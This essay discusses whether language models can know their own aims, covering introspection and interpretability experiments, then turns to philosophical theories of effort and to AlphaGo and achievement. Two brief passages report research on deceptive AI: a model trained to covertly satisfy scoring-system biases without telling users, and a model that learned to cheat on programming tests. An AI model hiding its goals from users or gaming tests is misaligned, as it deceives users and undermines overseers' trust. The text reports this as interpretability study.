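total = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ω₃o₃ + ω₄o₄ + ω₅o₅

Each ω is an importance score and each o is the amount of that attribute, on a common scale, here from 0 to 1. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a score of 80, floor area −40 and everything else 0, a condo with 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area gets 72 − 32 = 40. A condo with 0.5 for ceiling height and 0.1 for floor area gets 40 − 4 = 36. Macbeth chooses the first condo, even though it has more floor area, which he dislikes.

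The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed which option the character took but never gave the scores. The researchers estimated the scores each model was using from 5,000 new choices. These estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the random numbers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations, they told the model to imagine being Macbeth and to report how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without revealing its choice. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the estimated scores.

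| What the researchers tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, as guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, as reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting other characters' scores | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences for new characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences for new characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

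A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the scores. The original models did hardly better than chance, so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense about what people want in a condo. They also weren't working out their preferences from their own choices, because no conversation included both a choice and a reported score. The results for new characters are harder to interpret, because common sense about which cereal Jean Valjean would like could produce both the choices and the reports.

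Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They point out that training on the choices might also have given the models a disposition to report the right scores without introspection. This possibility matters less for whether models can know their aims than for whether they can observe their own workings, because Anscombe's practical knowledge doesn't come from introspection either. The more important question for knowledge of aims is whether the report depends on the same state that guides the choice, and this experiment doesn't show that it does.

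Another weakness of the design is that the model chooses on Macbeth's behalf and reports what Macbeth cares about. It may have learned a fact about a fictional condo buyer and used it for both tasks, much as a personal shopper might learn a client's taste from past purchases. The model could then state something its training examples never stated, but this would not show that it knows what it is itself trying to do.

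In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has information about itself that others lack. They trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models trained on the same data did, which suggests that the data was not its only source. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. But as Plunkett and colleagues explain, a model could make such a prediction by silently working out its answer and then identifying the feature. Without knowing anything about how she remembers it, a person can predict that she will say "Paris" when you ask her for the capital of France.

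### A sum and a rhyme

Models also give fluent accounts of themselves that are wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The blog post *how a llm thinks* treats the mismatch as a sign that the model does not know how it thinks.

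The model presumably took its account from explanations of arithmetic in its training text. This is a clear case of learned talk, and it shows why a plausible self-description is weak evidence without a control like Plunkett's random scores. But the model was wrong about how it got the answer, not about what answer it was looking for. Similarly, a violinist who describes her fingering wrongly still knows that she is trying to play in tune.

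The same study found that the model pursued an aim before putting it into words. The researchers gave the model a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that it had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit" inside the network, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal state for "fight" with the one for "light" at every position in the text, the model ended the line with "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme.

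This result meets the test from the trolley example, because changing the target word changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This suggests that the model had the rhyme as its goal while it wrote the line. But the goal lasted for only one line and came from the verse the model was continuing. Training gave the model the ability to plan a rhyme, but not the aim of writing "fight".

### Asking about a planted thought

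If a model's reports depend on its internal states, changing a state should change the report. Lindsey (2026, first released in 2025) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by adding patterns that represent concepts to a model's activations. To get the pattern for bread, for example, he recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern and asked whether it noticed anything.

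Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey didn't just ask the model what it was thinking about, because it could have answered correctly without recognising anything about its own state. If an experimenter stimulates whatever makes a model say "love", the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. A yes-or-no question is harder to answer correctly by accident, because the pattern for "bread" doesn't contain the answer "yes". The patterns also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The questions about risk lacked this safeguard, since "risk" was itself the correct answer.

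In one failed trial, researchers injected the concept of the ocean, and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept affected what the model wrote even though the model denied detecting it, so a state can guide what a model does without the model being able to report it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what a model intends. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had said it, at a point where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he repeated the test and also planted the pattern for bread in the activations before the word, the model accepted that it had meant to say it. Its judgment about its own intention therefore depends partly on its earlier internal state, not just on how well the word fits the conversation.

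However, the model mistook a thought for an intention if the planted pattern was only a thought about bread, though it may have been right if the pattern left it about to say "bread". Ruben held that anyone who believes he has tried has tried, but an experimenter who can plant the evidence for that belief has good reason to doubt this.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test for planted thoughts on large open-weight models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't tell which concept had been planted, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting that something is unusual does little to help a model know its goal, because that requires knowing what the goal is. However, Lindsey's successful trials show that Claude could sometimes identify the concept as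 well.

Training may explain why a system gives reports of a certain kind, but a report can still be accurate because of the state it describes. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, used fine-tuning to raise a small model's accuracy at the same task from 0.4 to 85 per cent, which shows that such reports can be taught. The model also answered correctly in cases it had not trained on, which it could do only if its answers depended on what the experimenter had planted. Children also have to learn how to report a headache, and this doesn't make their reports groundless.

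### Words the model is ready to say

The state that held "fight" in the rhyming experiment is one of those that Gurnee and colleagues call *verbalizable*, which they define by its effects. As a language model processes each word, every layer holds a long list of activations. Call the list at some layer h and the list at the final layer h_final. The final list determines which word the model will produce. Calculus shows how a small change in h would change h_final, both at that word and at later ones. The researchers averaged these effects over a thousand texts:

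J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying a list of activations by J estimates their average effect on the final layer, and the model's last step turns that estimate into a ranking of words. The top words are those that the activations generally dispose the model to say, now or later. The effect is averaged over many texts because in a single text the activations might lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that text.

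These verbalizable states make up a small part of the model's activity. About 25 of the word patterns are usually active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. But they have a large influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They split the internal pattern for each item into a verbalizable part and the rest, then tried to change the model's answer by swapping one part or the other for that of a different item. Swapping the verbalizable part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up about 93 per cent of the pattern, did so in 5 per cent.

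In the most revealing experiment, the model continues a passage whose lines have a fixed width. It starts each new line at about the right place, so it must be keeping track of the line's length. But no numbers appear among the verbalizable words, and an intervention that would change any number in the forties to one in the sixties doesn't affect where the line ends. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers do appear. In one example the model answers 46, and the intervention changes its answer to 65. If someone asks only for the first letter of the number, the model answers "F", and the intervention changes this to "S".

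A model can therefore use information about length in two ways. When it is only breaking lines, it uses the information for that activity alone, much as a speaker uses a tacit grasp of where "wanna" is allowed. When a question calls for the number, the model can use the same information for whatever the task requires. Stich thought that beliefs differ from subdoxastic states by combining freely with one another. The verbalizable state for France behaves much more like a belief. When the researchers replaced it with the state for China, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Replacements of this kind produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and a stronger version did so in 101.

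### Whether a verbalizable goal is an explicit one

Verbalizable states seem to put a goal in the form that explicit awareness requires, because they influence both what the model reports and how it reasons. But explicit awareness also requires knowing that one is trying to reach the goal, and these states don't obviously provide that knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues' method produces a list of words without showing how the words are related. If "fight" is on the list, the model may be planning to write the word, or it may just be thinking about soldiers. We know it was planning to write the word only from what happened when the researchers replaced it. A model that explicitly knew its aim would have to represent "fight" as the word it was trying to reach.

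Some results hint at this further kind of representation. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the words on the list included "orange", but also "thinking" and "focused". They also told it *not* to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden thought nearly always appeared among its verbalizable states. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials, and "damn" appeared in 82 per cent. In an earlier version of the model, not yet trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent.

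The model seems to detect that it has failed at what it was trying to do. This may be comparable to the surprise of Landry's patient, which showed that he had been trying to move his limb, but Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative. Because the model failed in nearly every trial, the experiment can't tell us whether the words came from the failure or from the instruction. We would need trials in which the model succeeded, to see whether "damn" disappeared.

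The study also examined a model with a goal that came from training. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained the model to believe that the systems that score its answers have certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy those biases without telling the user. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the model's verbalizable words as it began to answer ordinary questions, including "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version of the model without this training. So a model can have words related to a trained goal ready for use even when it doesn't mention them and the conversation is about something else.

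This doesn't yet show that a goal absorbed only from examples can become explicit. Marks's model had learned beliefs about the scoring systems, unlike Betley's models, which had learned only from examples of the behaviour. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had read documents about cheating on programming tests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent before reward had taught it to cheat, so such words may partly reflect what a model has read. A word can also be present without guiding the behaviour. When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among its verbalizable words, but the model kept writing in Spanish even when the researchers replaced that word with "French".

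The awareness requirement can also fail in the opposite way, because a goal might guide a model without appearing on the list at all. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised routine could bypass the verbalizable states, as line-breaking does. Their method also covers only concepts that the model can name with a single word or part of a word, so a goal that takes a sentence to describe might be available to the model and still not show up clearly.

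A more direct test would combine the secret-word game with the rhyming experiment. Researchers would find the state that makes the fine-tuned model steer conversations towards "ring", change it to stand for "spring", and see whether the model both steered towards the new word and named it as its target. To pass, the model would also have to say that another player was aiming for a different word, if the conversation made that clear. A model that passed would have a goal from training, and its behaviour and its reports about that goal would depend on the same state. It would be hard to deny that such a model knew what it was trying to do, at least if being useful for action and reasoning is what makes a state knowledge.

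The experiments so far support only the conclusion that some states inside language models influence both what the models do and what they accurately report, and that training can produce tendencies a model can describe without having read a description of them. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of availability for reasoning and speech *access consciousness*, and distinguish it from subjective experience, or what it feels like to be in a state.

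According to global workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited them to comment on the new study, and they replied in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Verbalizable states are widely available in this way, but in the brain the theory relies on signals that travel in loops, and a language model has no such loops while it computes a single word. Even if the comparison holds, these experiments don't test theories that make consciousness depend on biology or the brain's physical structure. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

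In one of their experiments, the model's most active verbalizable states seemed to help it write about feelings, whether or not it has any. When they suppressed these states and asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but its account became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when they asked it to imagine someone opening a letter from a person who had not written in years. The model described what happened but said much less about how it felt.

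## Holding up a weight and doing a hard sum, and what effort consists in

People can know exactly what they are trying to do and still make very little effort, so effort needs its own explanation. Most people would say that it takes effort to hold a two-kilogram weight at arm's length for three minutes, and also to multiply 47 by 86 in your head, although the weight doesn't move and the sum hardly involves your body. In their survey of the field, *Efforts and their Feelings*, Bermúdez and Massin find wide agreement that an effort is an action aimed at a goal, but theories differ about what else it has to be.

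Exercise physiologists sometimes equate physical effort with physical activity, meaning bodily movement that muscles produce and that uses energy. Massin objects that your leg moves in this way when a doctor taps your knee, yet you make no effort. The definition also excludes the effort of holding up a weight, because your arm stays still. And it limits effort to creatures with muscles, though some robots move using motors or compressed air, and placozoa, tiny sea animals, move without muscles.

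A more recent definition equates physical effort with the level of activity in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, that accompanies starting or continuing a behaviour. Massin replies that an effort is not a level of anything, and that moving a finger slightly is not a great effort even if it follows intense activity in the visual cortex. This definition would also rule out efforts by fish, octopuses and robots just because they have no cortex. Neither definition mentions a goal, so neither can explain how an effort can fail.

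### Force and resistance

Massin proposes that you make a physical effort when you exert a force on a body to make it accelerate or stay at rest. Gravity pulls the two-kilogram weight down with a force of about 20 newtons, and you push up with the same force. Your effort succeeds because the weight stays where you want it. A shelf would exert the same force, but it makes no effort because it has no goal. The force also has to cause the success, so if you push a door and it opens only because a sensor has detected you, your effort has failed.

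Massin distinguishes the magnitude of an effort, the total force you exert, from its intensity, the part of that force that an opposing force cancels. While you hold the weight still, both are 20 newtons. If you use 25 newtons to start lifting it, the magnitude is 25 but the intensity is still 20, and the other five newtons accelerate the weight. In one of his examples, a man is used to forcing a stiff lock, and someone repairs it without telling him. He turns the key as hard as ever and the lock flies open. The magnitude of his effort is the same as before, but its intensity is lower.

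The theory is harder to apply to the sum, since you aren't pushing anything. Massin suggests that philosophers could develop a general theory of forces that is not restricted to physics, much as they have extended the idea of a part from physical objects to arguments and institutions. Nobody has yet worked out such a theory, but under it, resisting a piece of chocolate would consist in exerting a mental force against the one that draws you to it. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Definition of Efforts*, Massin points out that people already talk about willpower and being torn between desires, but he leaves open whether to take such talk literally.

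Even with such a theory, the sum would be a less natural example than the chocolate. If you are tempted to give up and look out of the window, you have something to resist. But much of the work is remembering that 80 times 47 is 3,760 while you calculate that 6 times 47 is 282, and if you forget the first number, that isn't because something was pushing against you.

### Energy, attention and other resources

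On a resource theory, making an effort means using a limited resource to reach a goal. When someone holds up a weight, the obvious resource is energy. Massin thinks the energy theory and his own count exactly the same things as physical efforts, because physicists can state classical mechanics in terms of either force or energy and get the same results.

Whether holding up a weight takes energy depends on which energy we count. The mechanical energy you give an object is the force you exert multiplied by the distance the object moves, which here is zero. But your muscles use energy to stay contracted, and they turn it into heat. A theory that effort consists in using energy can therefore explain your effort only by counting the energy used inside your body, which depends on how your body works. A robot arm with locked joints could hold the same weight with the same force and use almost no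 energy.

Resource theorists can say more about the sum, where the resource could be a capacity that is limited but doesn't run out, such as attention or the short-term memory in which you keep 3,760. While you are using that memory for the sum, you have little room in it for a telephone number. This account is more plausible than the influential proposal that mental effort uses up a store of willpower, perhaps fuelled by glucose. Bermúdez and Massin report that most researchers now regard that programme as a failure because its main results did not replicate. People who have just done a demanding task also do better on the next one if offered a larger reward, which would be surprising if they had simply run out of something.

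Massin objects that resource theories make effort tiring by definition. He imagines a being with unlimited energy who grimaces in pain when lifting heavy weights but never gets tired. This being seems to make efforts, though it has no shortage of anything. The objection works against theories that require the resource to be scarce. But someone who defines effort only as energy spent on a goal can agree that the tireless being makes efforts, and could say the same of a machine plugged into the mains.

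His other main reason for preferring forces is that we think of efforts as meeting resistance, whereas a resource theory accounts only for what they use up. I find this persuasive for the weight, where gravity opposes you. For the sum, it seems more natural to say that it uses up your attention than that it resists you.

### A feeling that arrives late

Juan Pablo Bermúdez defines an effort as an action accompanied by a feeling of effort. This covers both holding up a weight and doing a hard sum, without appealing to mental forces or mental fuel. To avoid defining effort in terms of itself, he identifies the feeling by its role, which is to incline people to stop what they are doing. Your aching arm makes you want to put the weight down, and halfway through the sum you may want to reach for a calculator.

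Massin's earlier paper gives several reasons for denying that efforts are feelings. For example, we *have* feelings but *make* efforts, and efforts can succeed or fail. When we praise a student for her efforts, we aren't praising her for how she felt. These are good objections to the old view that effort is just a sensation, but they don't refute Bermúdez, who thinks an effort is an action that a feeling must accompany.

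Massin's example of a light weight is more of a problem for Bermúdez's definition. Suppose you hold the weight up for ninety seconds before it starts to feel hard. By that definition, your effort begins at the ninetieth second, although you have been doing the same thing with your arm all along. It seems more accurate to say that your effort began when you picked up the weight and that you started to feel it later.

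Bermúdez and Massin describe a refined definition, in which your action becomes an effort only when the feeling arrives and you choose to continue in spite of it. This describes well what we admire in someone who refuses to give up, but it still implies that you made no effort for the first ninety seconds, when you were already holding the weight up against gravity. Massin admits that the disagreement is partly verbal, since nobody denies that there are both exertions of force and actions that feel effortful. I think his use of "effort" is closer to the ordinary one, at least for weights.

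Experiments also suggest that the feeling of effort doesn't depend on sensing the muscles at work. James thought the feeling came from the body, as when his paralysed man felt his frown and his clenched fist. His opponents thought it reflected the commands the brain sends out. To test this, researchers gave people an epidural anaesthetic, which blocks signals from the muscles to the brain, and asked them to exercise. Participants still reported more effort as they exerted themselves more, which supports James's opponents.

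### Deciding how much effort to make

Psychologists have also asked why effort feels unpleasant when it is so often worthwhile. According to Robert Kurzban and colleagues, we unconsciously keep estimating the value of the best thing we could be doing instead, and the higher the estimate, the more effortful the present task feels. Massin gives the example of working on a mathematical problem. You give up little if you would otherwise be daydreaming, but more if you would otherwise be having dinner with friends.

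This explains why the sum becomes more of a struggle when a friend rings to invite you out. But if it were a theory of effort itself, it would imply that the invitation increases your effort even if you go on calculating exactly as before, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible as a theory of the feeling of effort, though it still seems incomplete, because a weight gets harder to hold up even when you have no other use for your arm.

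Amitai Shenhav and colleagues propose a more general account, the theory of the *expected value of control*. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes control as the mental processes that direct what you do to achieve outcomes that habit could not. If you know your tables, you can say what 7 times 8 is by habit, but you need control to multiply 47 by 86. When you hold up a weight, you need control once you have to overcome the urge to lower your arm.

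According to the theory, people choose the amount of control for which the expected benefit exceeds the cost by the most. *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression* expresses this as a formula:

U(f) = V_c · P(f) + V_e · (1 − P(f)) − η · f

Here f is the amount of control, V_c is the value of a correct answer and V_e is the value of a wrong one. P(f) is the person's own estimate of her chance of answering correctly with that much control, and η is the amount each unit of control subtracts from U. She chooses the f that makes U as large as possible.

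Suppose a wrong answer to the sum is worth nothing to you and each unit of control takes away 2 points. The table compares a prize of 10 points with a prize of 30, using invented chances of success.

| Units of control | Chance of a correct answer | U with a prize of 10 | U with a prize of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

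With one unit and the smaller prize, for example, U is 10 × 0.5 − 2 = 3. The best choice is two units for the smaller prize and three for the larger one. A fourth unit isn't worth it even for the larger prize, because it raises your chance of success by only 0.05, which adds 1.5 points to U, while the unit itself subtracts 2.

The size of the prize doesn't matter if control makes no difference to the result. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* gives the example of a student who thinks her grade depends mostly on the examiner's favouritism. She is likely to study less, however important the exam is. If your chance of winning were 0.5 whatever you did, the best amount of control would be zero for either prize. If control had no downside and more of it kept improving your chances, you would do best to use all you had. The formula therefore explains why people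 who care about a result still hold back.

The formula predicts how much f a person will choose, but it doesn't explain what effort is, because it leaves open what f measures. In the paper on depression, f is the amount of cognitive resources the person uses, so the formula amounts to a resource theory of effort with a rule for how much of the resource to use.

Shenhav and colleagues have also described effort as what mediates between a person's capacity and her performance. A runner who can manage 20 kilometres an hour but runs at 10 is making a limited effort. Bermúdez and Massin object that more effort doesn't always improve performance. People can work hard on a trick question and still get it wrong, and athletes sometimes lose a well-practised skill because they try to control every movement.

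Other psychologists add that effort consists in intensifying an activity. Bermúdez and Massin reply that a sprinter leaving the starting blocks makes an effort before she has any activity to intensify. If the activity is already an effort, intensifying it is just making more effort, so the definition is circular.

### Amount, difficulty and trying one's hardest

Suppose a child holds up the same two-kilogram weight as you. You both exert 20 newtons, so by Massin's measures your efforts are equal, but the child's is clearly more difficult. In his earlier paper, he explained this by adding a second effort. The child makes the same physical effort against gravity as you, but a greater mental effort to keep going, because holding up the weight is more unpleasant for her.

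In his later paper, Massin says that we can't define difficulty but know it from experience. It comes from the resistance and also depends on the person's strength and tiredness. He thinks the force someone exerts, divided by the greatest force she could exert, represents these factors well. If you could hold up 100 newtons and the child only 25, you are using 20 per cent of your strength and she is using 80. If your limit falls to 25 newtons after three minutes, your effort has become as difficult as hers, although you are exerting the same force as before.

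Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, argues that the word "effort" has two meanings. *Absolute-effort* is the amount of your physical and mental resources that you devote to a task. *Percentage-effort* is the share of your available resources that you devote to it. He compares a billionaire who gives 31 million dollars to a political campaign, which is 1 per cent of his wealth, with a man who gives 2,500 dollars, which is half of his. The billionaire has made by far the greater financial effort in absolute terms, but the poorer man has made the greater effort as a percentage of his wealth.

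The distinction clarifies what it means to try one's hardest. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose theory of achievement relies on effort, thinks that some people can try harder than others. Von Kriegstein replies that this is true of absolute-effort, because some people have more strength or mental capacity to use, but not of percentage-effort, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of what she has.

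He adapts an example of Bradford's in which a fairy godmother secretly gives a runner ten times her usual capacity for five minutes of a race. The runner doesn't notice and keeps running exactly as before, even when a friend who knows about the magic shouts that she can try harder now. Afterwards she sincerely insists that she never eased off. She is right about her absolute-effort but wrong about her percentage-effort, which had fallen to a tenth of what it was. So even if people always know that they are trying, they can be mistaken about how hard they are trying.

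It isn't always clear what the percentage is a percentage of. Someone who works for ten hours at half her maximum has surely made more effort than someone who works for one hour at 60 per cent. Von Kriegstein therefore compares everything you did towards a goal with everything you could have done between adopting the goal and the last moment when you could reach it. If the goal has no deadline, that moment is your death, and he accepts that people who die young make a greater percentage-effort for the same amount of work. If a program's owners could run it indefinitely, there would be no total to compare its work with.

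In another of his examples, two children are equally good at mathematics and get the same score in a test. One enjoys it and the other keeps wanting to think about a novel, and only the second is exhausted afterwards. Von Kriegstein thinks the second child had two tasks, the mathematics and resisting the novel, and used some of her mental resources for each. He denies that forcing herself was a special kind of effort. Athletes who are completely absorbed in their sport may say that it felt effortless, but he thinks they worked extremely hard without having to resist any temptation.

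### Exertion and focus on the goal

All these theories measure effort by how much it drains a person or how it feels. *Two Concepts of Effort* (2022) calls this *E-effort*, which covers the energy and time people put in and the hardship they endure, and contrasts it with *T-effort*. Making a T-effort means concentrating on the goal and aiming to do whatever it takes to reach it, which may involve less exertion.

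You could multiply 47 by 86 in the usual way, keeping several numbers in mind, or you could notice that 47 is 3 less than 50, so the answer is 4,300 minus 258, which is 4,042. The second method takes less E-effort, but to find it you have to think about the answer you want instead of just carrying on with the usual method. Similarly, you can put the weight on a table if you only want to keep it off the floor, but that won't help if you want to strengthen your arm.

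A person's E-effort can also be enormous when he isn't doing what he thinks it takes to succeed. Von Kriegstein imagines a man who keeps working at a strategy after deciding that it won't succeed, and calls this wasted effort. Someone could reasonably tell the man to try harder, as long as they didn't mean that he should do more of the same.

### What a machine would need

A robot arm that holds up two kilograms already exerts the force that Massin requires for effort. It would also need the goal of keeping the weight up, which he describes as an intention and as the psychological part of the effort. Many ordinary robots make efforts if a stored height that guides the arm counts as such a goal, but they may not if a goal requires more than a thermostat has.

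To make an effort at the multiplication, a computer would need to exert a non-physical force and probably meet some resistance to it. In his earlier paper, Massin held that there is no effort without resistance. He gave the example of a world Descartes imagined, in which everything moves away as fast as our hands approach it, and said that nobody there could make an effort to move anything. He later allowed for unresisted efforts with an intensity of zero, but he doubts that any effort could be wholly unresisted. So a computer that meets no opposition might do sums without making an effort.

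The resource theory requires a computer to use resources for a goal of its own. This looks easier to satisfy, because every computer uses electricity and processing time, but a pocket calculator uses them only for its owner's goal. Von Kriegstein's version adds that the agent must be able to direct the resources. The amount of blood you donate is a poor measure of your effort, because you can't direct your blood as you direct your limbs and thoughts. A program would therefore have to control how much processing it devoted to a task, instead of receiving a fixed amount from an engineer. To try its hardest, it would also need a limit it could reach.

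A programmer could build a system that follows the control formula. It would estimate how much another second of calculation was likely to improve its answer and stop when the improvement no longer justified continuing. It would need some disadvantage to weigh against the improvement, such as a penalty for delay or, as in Kurzban's theory, another task that needs the same processor. The system would decide how much to do in the way the theory says people decide. Whether what it rations counts as effort would still depend on one of the other theories.

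Bermúdez's definition is the most demanding, because it requires a feeling. A robot arm could have a signal that played the role he gives to the feeling of effort, growing stronger as the motors heated up and inclining the arm to put the weight down. But by his definition, the arm would make no effort unless it felt something, however long it held the weight. We couldn't determine whether it felt anything by measuring its power consumption or watching what it did.

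T-effort requires a goal that guides the choice of means, but it requires no feeling. Someone who complains that a chatbot didn't try hard enough may mean that it stopped calculating too soon, or that it worked at length on something she hadn't asked for. More computation might help with the first problem but could easily make the second worse.

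## AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and whether it was an achievement

People often consider how much effort something took when deciding how much credit to give for it. In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in a Go match in Seoul. Philosophers disagree about whether the win was an achievement for AlphaGo or only a result that would have been an achievement for a person.

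In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 intersections, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. In 2004, a computer scientist still called Go one of the grand problems of artificial intelligence, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo. AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee Sedol, which decided the match, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, sat across from Lee and placed its stones, copying the moves from a screen.

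### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A program could play Go perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games for any computer to do this. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo reduced the work with two neural networks. The *policy network* estimates the probability that a strong human player would choose each legal move in a position. It learned this from about 30 million positions in games between people. The *value network* estimates who will win from a position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that a version of AlphaGo had played against itself. The policy network lets the program skip moves that no good player would consider, and the value network lets it evaluate a position without following every line of play to the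 end.

Before each move, AlphaGo runs a *tree search*, which means that it works through many thousands of possible continuations that branch out from the present position. At each step of a continuation, it picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations that have gone through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough game played out from there, and uses this average to update Q for every move in the continuation. When its time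 runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The formula explains how AlphaGo could play a move that its own policy network rated as very unlikely. Its 37th move in the second game baffled Lee and the commentators, and according to the Prindle Institute, the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. Suppose that c is 5 and that the search begins by trying only move A, which has a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.1. Move B, which is untried, has a P of 0.0001 and a Q of 0. After 100 continuations, A scores about 0.35 and B 0.005. After 50,000, A scores 0.111 and B 0.112, so the search tries B. If the positions B leads to look good, its Q goes up and the search keeps coming back to it.

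David Silver of DeepMind said of the 37th move that AlphaGo "discovered this for itself, through its own process of introspection and analysis". "Analysis" seems fair, but "introspection" is misleading, because the search examined possible positions on the board rather than AlphaGo's own states.

### Winning by half a point

The value network estimates the chance of winning, not the margin, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and can choose between a quiet move with a 95 per cent chance of winning by about a point and an invasion with an 85 per cent chance of winning by about twenty. It will play the quiet move. Moves like this looked slack to people watching, because AlphaGo seemed to be giving away points for nothing.

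AlphaGo's slack moves are useful evidence about its goal. In a close game, a player who wants to win and a player who wants as many points as possible will mostly choose the same moves. Their choices differ when they are well ahead, and AlphaGo's play then fits the goal of winning. Similarly, when the CoinRun researchers made the wall permeable, aiming for the wall and going right led to different behavior. A spectator who concluded that AlphaGo had stopped trying hard would be mistaken if trying hard means doing what it takes to reach the goal.

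In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move in the middle of the board, move 78, and AlphaGo answered badly. Its estimated chance of winning stayed favourable for several more moves while its position collapsed. Once the estimate dropped, AlphaGo began to play moves that looked absurd to professionals, because they could work only if Lee missed an obvious reply. A program that maximises its chance of winning will tend to do this when every sensible move leads to a loss. AlphaGo then resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold its engineers had set.

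AlphaGo's goal is also easier to find than those of the game-playing networks that learned only from reward, because its engineers wrote the rule that makes the search prefer moves with a high Q. If they reversed that rule for AlphaGo's own turns, the program would use the same value network to look for ways to lose. It would do so inefficiently, because the policy network would still suggest the moves of strong players. The value network is like the warehouse trolley's map, and the search rule is like the setting that determines where the trolley goes. AlphaGo therefore has a good claim to pass the test for a tacit goal, but it is a poor example of a goal held only in trained weights, because part of its goal is in ordinary program code.

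### What Bradford requires of an achievement

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) is the starting point for most of the debate. By her own summary in *Failure*, an achievement must be difficult and the achiever must bring it about competently. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but riding to the top in a helicopter isn't, because it isn't difficult. Difficulty depends on the person. Tying your shoes is no achievement if you do it every morning, but it is one for a small child just learning, or for someone with only one hand free. For Bradford, a difficult activity is one that involves a lot of effort, and she treats the ability to make efforts as part of the will.

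The second condition, competence, rules out flukes. Suppose Charlie, who has never played golf, swings wildly while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. He hasn't achieved a hole-in-one, however hard he swung. To act competently, in Bradford's sense, a person needs some understanding of what she is doing.

For Bradford, an achievement need not have been the achiever's goal. Inventors and scientists often find things they weren't looking for, and we still credit them with what they found. She ties goals to *success*, which she distinguishes from achievement. Peeling a banana is a success, because you get what you were after, but it is too easy to be an achievement. Someone who works hard and competently at something but fails has still achieved something. So whether AlphaGo was trying to win is a separate question from whether its win was an achievement.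 If winning was the program's goal and was easy for it, the win was a success but not an achievement.

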